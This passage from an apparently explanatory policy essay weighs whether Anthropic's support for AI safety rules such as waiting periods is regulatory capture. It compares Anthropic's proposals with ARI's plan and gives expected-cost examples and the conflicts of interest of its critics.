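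Other people without models to sell want stricter rules than Amodei does. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who thinks the waits Amodei proposes would still let AI progress speed up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably judge whether a particular model will be dangerous. They fear that case-by-case approval would let companies carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

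These comparisons give little support to the idea that Anthropic set its thresholds to catch startups, since ARI would exempt startups too. It is easier to suspect self-interest in the parts that leave Anthropic more freedom. Charlie Bullock, LawAI's policy director, points out that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted, the leaked October draft, would have barred the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. ARI would use a similar test for emergency orders but add the standards, the inspections and the duty to halt during a dispute.

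ARI isn't fully independent of Anthropic either. Its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, helped found Public First Action, the political group to which Anthropic gave $20 million. ARI also considered developers' current testing abilities when choosing which dangers its plan would cover, so some of its agreement with Anthropic may come from starting with the same industry practices. Despite the tie, ARI's plan would bind Anthropic more tightly than Anthropic's own June framework would. It would put government examiners in Anthropic's offices, so ARI probably didn't write it as a favour to the company.

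### Bills that never pass and practices adopted early

If a waiting period would cost a developer $600 million a year but has only a 2% chance of becoming law, the expected annual cost of supporting it is $12 million, which a large company might gladly pay for a better reputation. The experts behind the Future of Life Institute index found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring in public than their companies' business conduct and positions on legislation justified. The experts did not include Anthropic in that group, although Bullock would add it.

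But people also propose doomed laws because they believe in them. The Sanders–Casar bill has almost no chance while Trump can veto it, and hardly anyone doubts that its sponsors are sincere. Bullock suggests a better test, which is to write the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei has promised to make such laws one of his top priorities. Outsiders will have trouble using official records to check whether he keeps this promise, because American lobbying disclosures list the bills a company discussed with officials but not which side it took.

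Early adoption complicates the burden calculation. Suppose a leading developer starts a safety practice in 2026 that costs $50 million a year, then persuades Congress to require it from 2028. An analyst who starts the comparison in 2028 will find that the law costs the leader nothing and its rival $50 million a year. By then the leader has spent $100 million. If it adopted the practice because it was useful, that money is not a cost of the law. If it adopted the practice only to get it written into law, the money is an investment in a barrier to rivals, which the leader would not have made without the prospect of a law. The analyst therefore needs to know the leader's motive to calculate the burden, so the burden is poor evidence of the motive.

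ARI's plan could reward either kind of developer. The regulator would consider industry practice when updating its standards, so a company that showed a stronger precaution was feasible could lead the regulator to require it of everyone. This gives companies a reason to invent better precautions, but it also gives a rich company a reason to adopt expensive ones that its competitors will struggle to afford. The regulator would have to ask how much each precaution improves safety, as in the example of the filters.

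Anthropic's 14-day waiting period doesn't fit very well with the cynical view that developers propose rules mainly to bind their rivals. Amodei said he had described Anthropic's own steps "in the hope that they'll be useful to others". A company that wanted a law to place no new burden on it would have asked for a 14-day wait, but he is asking Congress for 60 to 90 days, which would add 46 to 76 days to the wait Anthropic has already adopted.

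### Mild rules, harsh rules and motives

A company may ask for a mild rule to avoid a harsh one, like the leader in the earlier example that preferred an audit bill to a liability law. This can pay off even if the harsh rule is unlikely. Suppose the mild rule costs a developer $0.5 billion, a ban would cost it $20 billion, and passing the mild rule reduces the chance of a ban from 5% to 2%. The expected saving is 3% of $20 billion, or $0.6 billion, so the developer's expected net gain is $0.1 billion. Comparing the mild rule only with no rule would miss that saving and show a $0.5 billion loss.

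The opposite mistake is to treat every moderate proposal as a trick. ARI's plan is much milder than a ban, even though ARI has no product to protect from one. One clue is whether the mild rule would prevent a harsher one later. Under ARI's plan, states could still pass stricter laws, and the federal rules would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed them. The leaked draft, by contrast, would have displaced some state laws without adopting the strong federal rules Amodei now wants, as one would expect from a company trying to limit future regulation. Bullock doesn't find it plausible that Anthropic wrote the draft that way by accident.

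Carpenter's model of drug approval has already shown why we can infer little about anyone's motive from a rule's effects. For example, the White House helped Moonshot by exempting open-weight models from testing, but nobody concludes that it was acting on Moonshot's behalf.

The R Street Institute offers more direct evidence of a motive. It says that prices for models of a given quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and that technical leadership has passed among five or six companies. Companies under that much competitive pressure would like some protection. But Google and Meta were under the same pressure when they opposed SB 1047, so competition alone cannot explain why one company asks for rules and another fights them.

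### Accusers with something to gain

People who accuse developers of capture often have money at stake too. In the example of the two filters, the careless developer saves $40 million a year if the law fails, whether or not its criticism of the law is correct. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which fought SB 1047 and helps fund the campaign against state AI laws, invested in Mistral in 2023. If Mistral deserves its last place in the Future of Life Institute index, it would have more work to do under a serious safety law than almost any other developer.

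Sacks is an investor as well. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he held 708 technology investments while advising the White House, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He denied any conflict of interest. Many of these companies buy models or build on open ones, so cheap models and light regulation would help them. Nvidia would benefit too if more companies bought chips to run open models themselves.

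Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes the reverse accusation that the case for removing safety rules to beat China survives because it serves powerful interests, including technology companies that prefer freedom to accountability. This argument has the same weakness as the charge against Anthropic, because it infers a purpose from who benefits. A senator can oppose regulation because he fears China, even if Nvidia profits as a result.

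Some companies have made both arguments. Abiri quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the White House about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The same submission asked for relief from state AI laws. OpenAI had reversed its position on state laws by the following year, so an observer who decided which companies to trust by the side they took would have had to change their mind about OpenAI.

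Readers are safer judging an accusation by how much of it others can check. Sacks says that a startup fine-tuning a large open model would inherit all the duties in Anthropic's draft. Readers can check that against the draft's definitions, regardless of his investments. His claim that Amodei is using fear as a business strategy depends on what Amodei privately believes, so readers have more reason to consider Sacks's investments when judging it.
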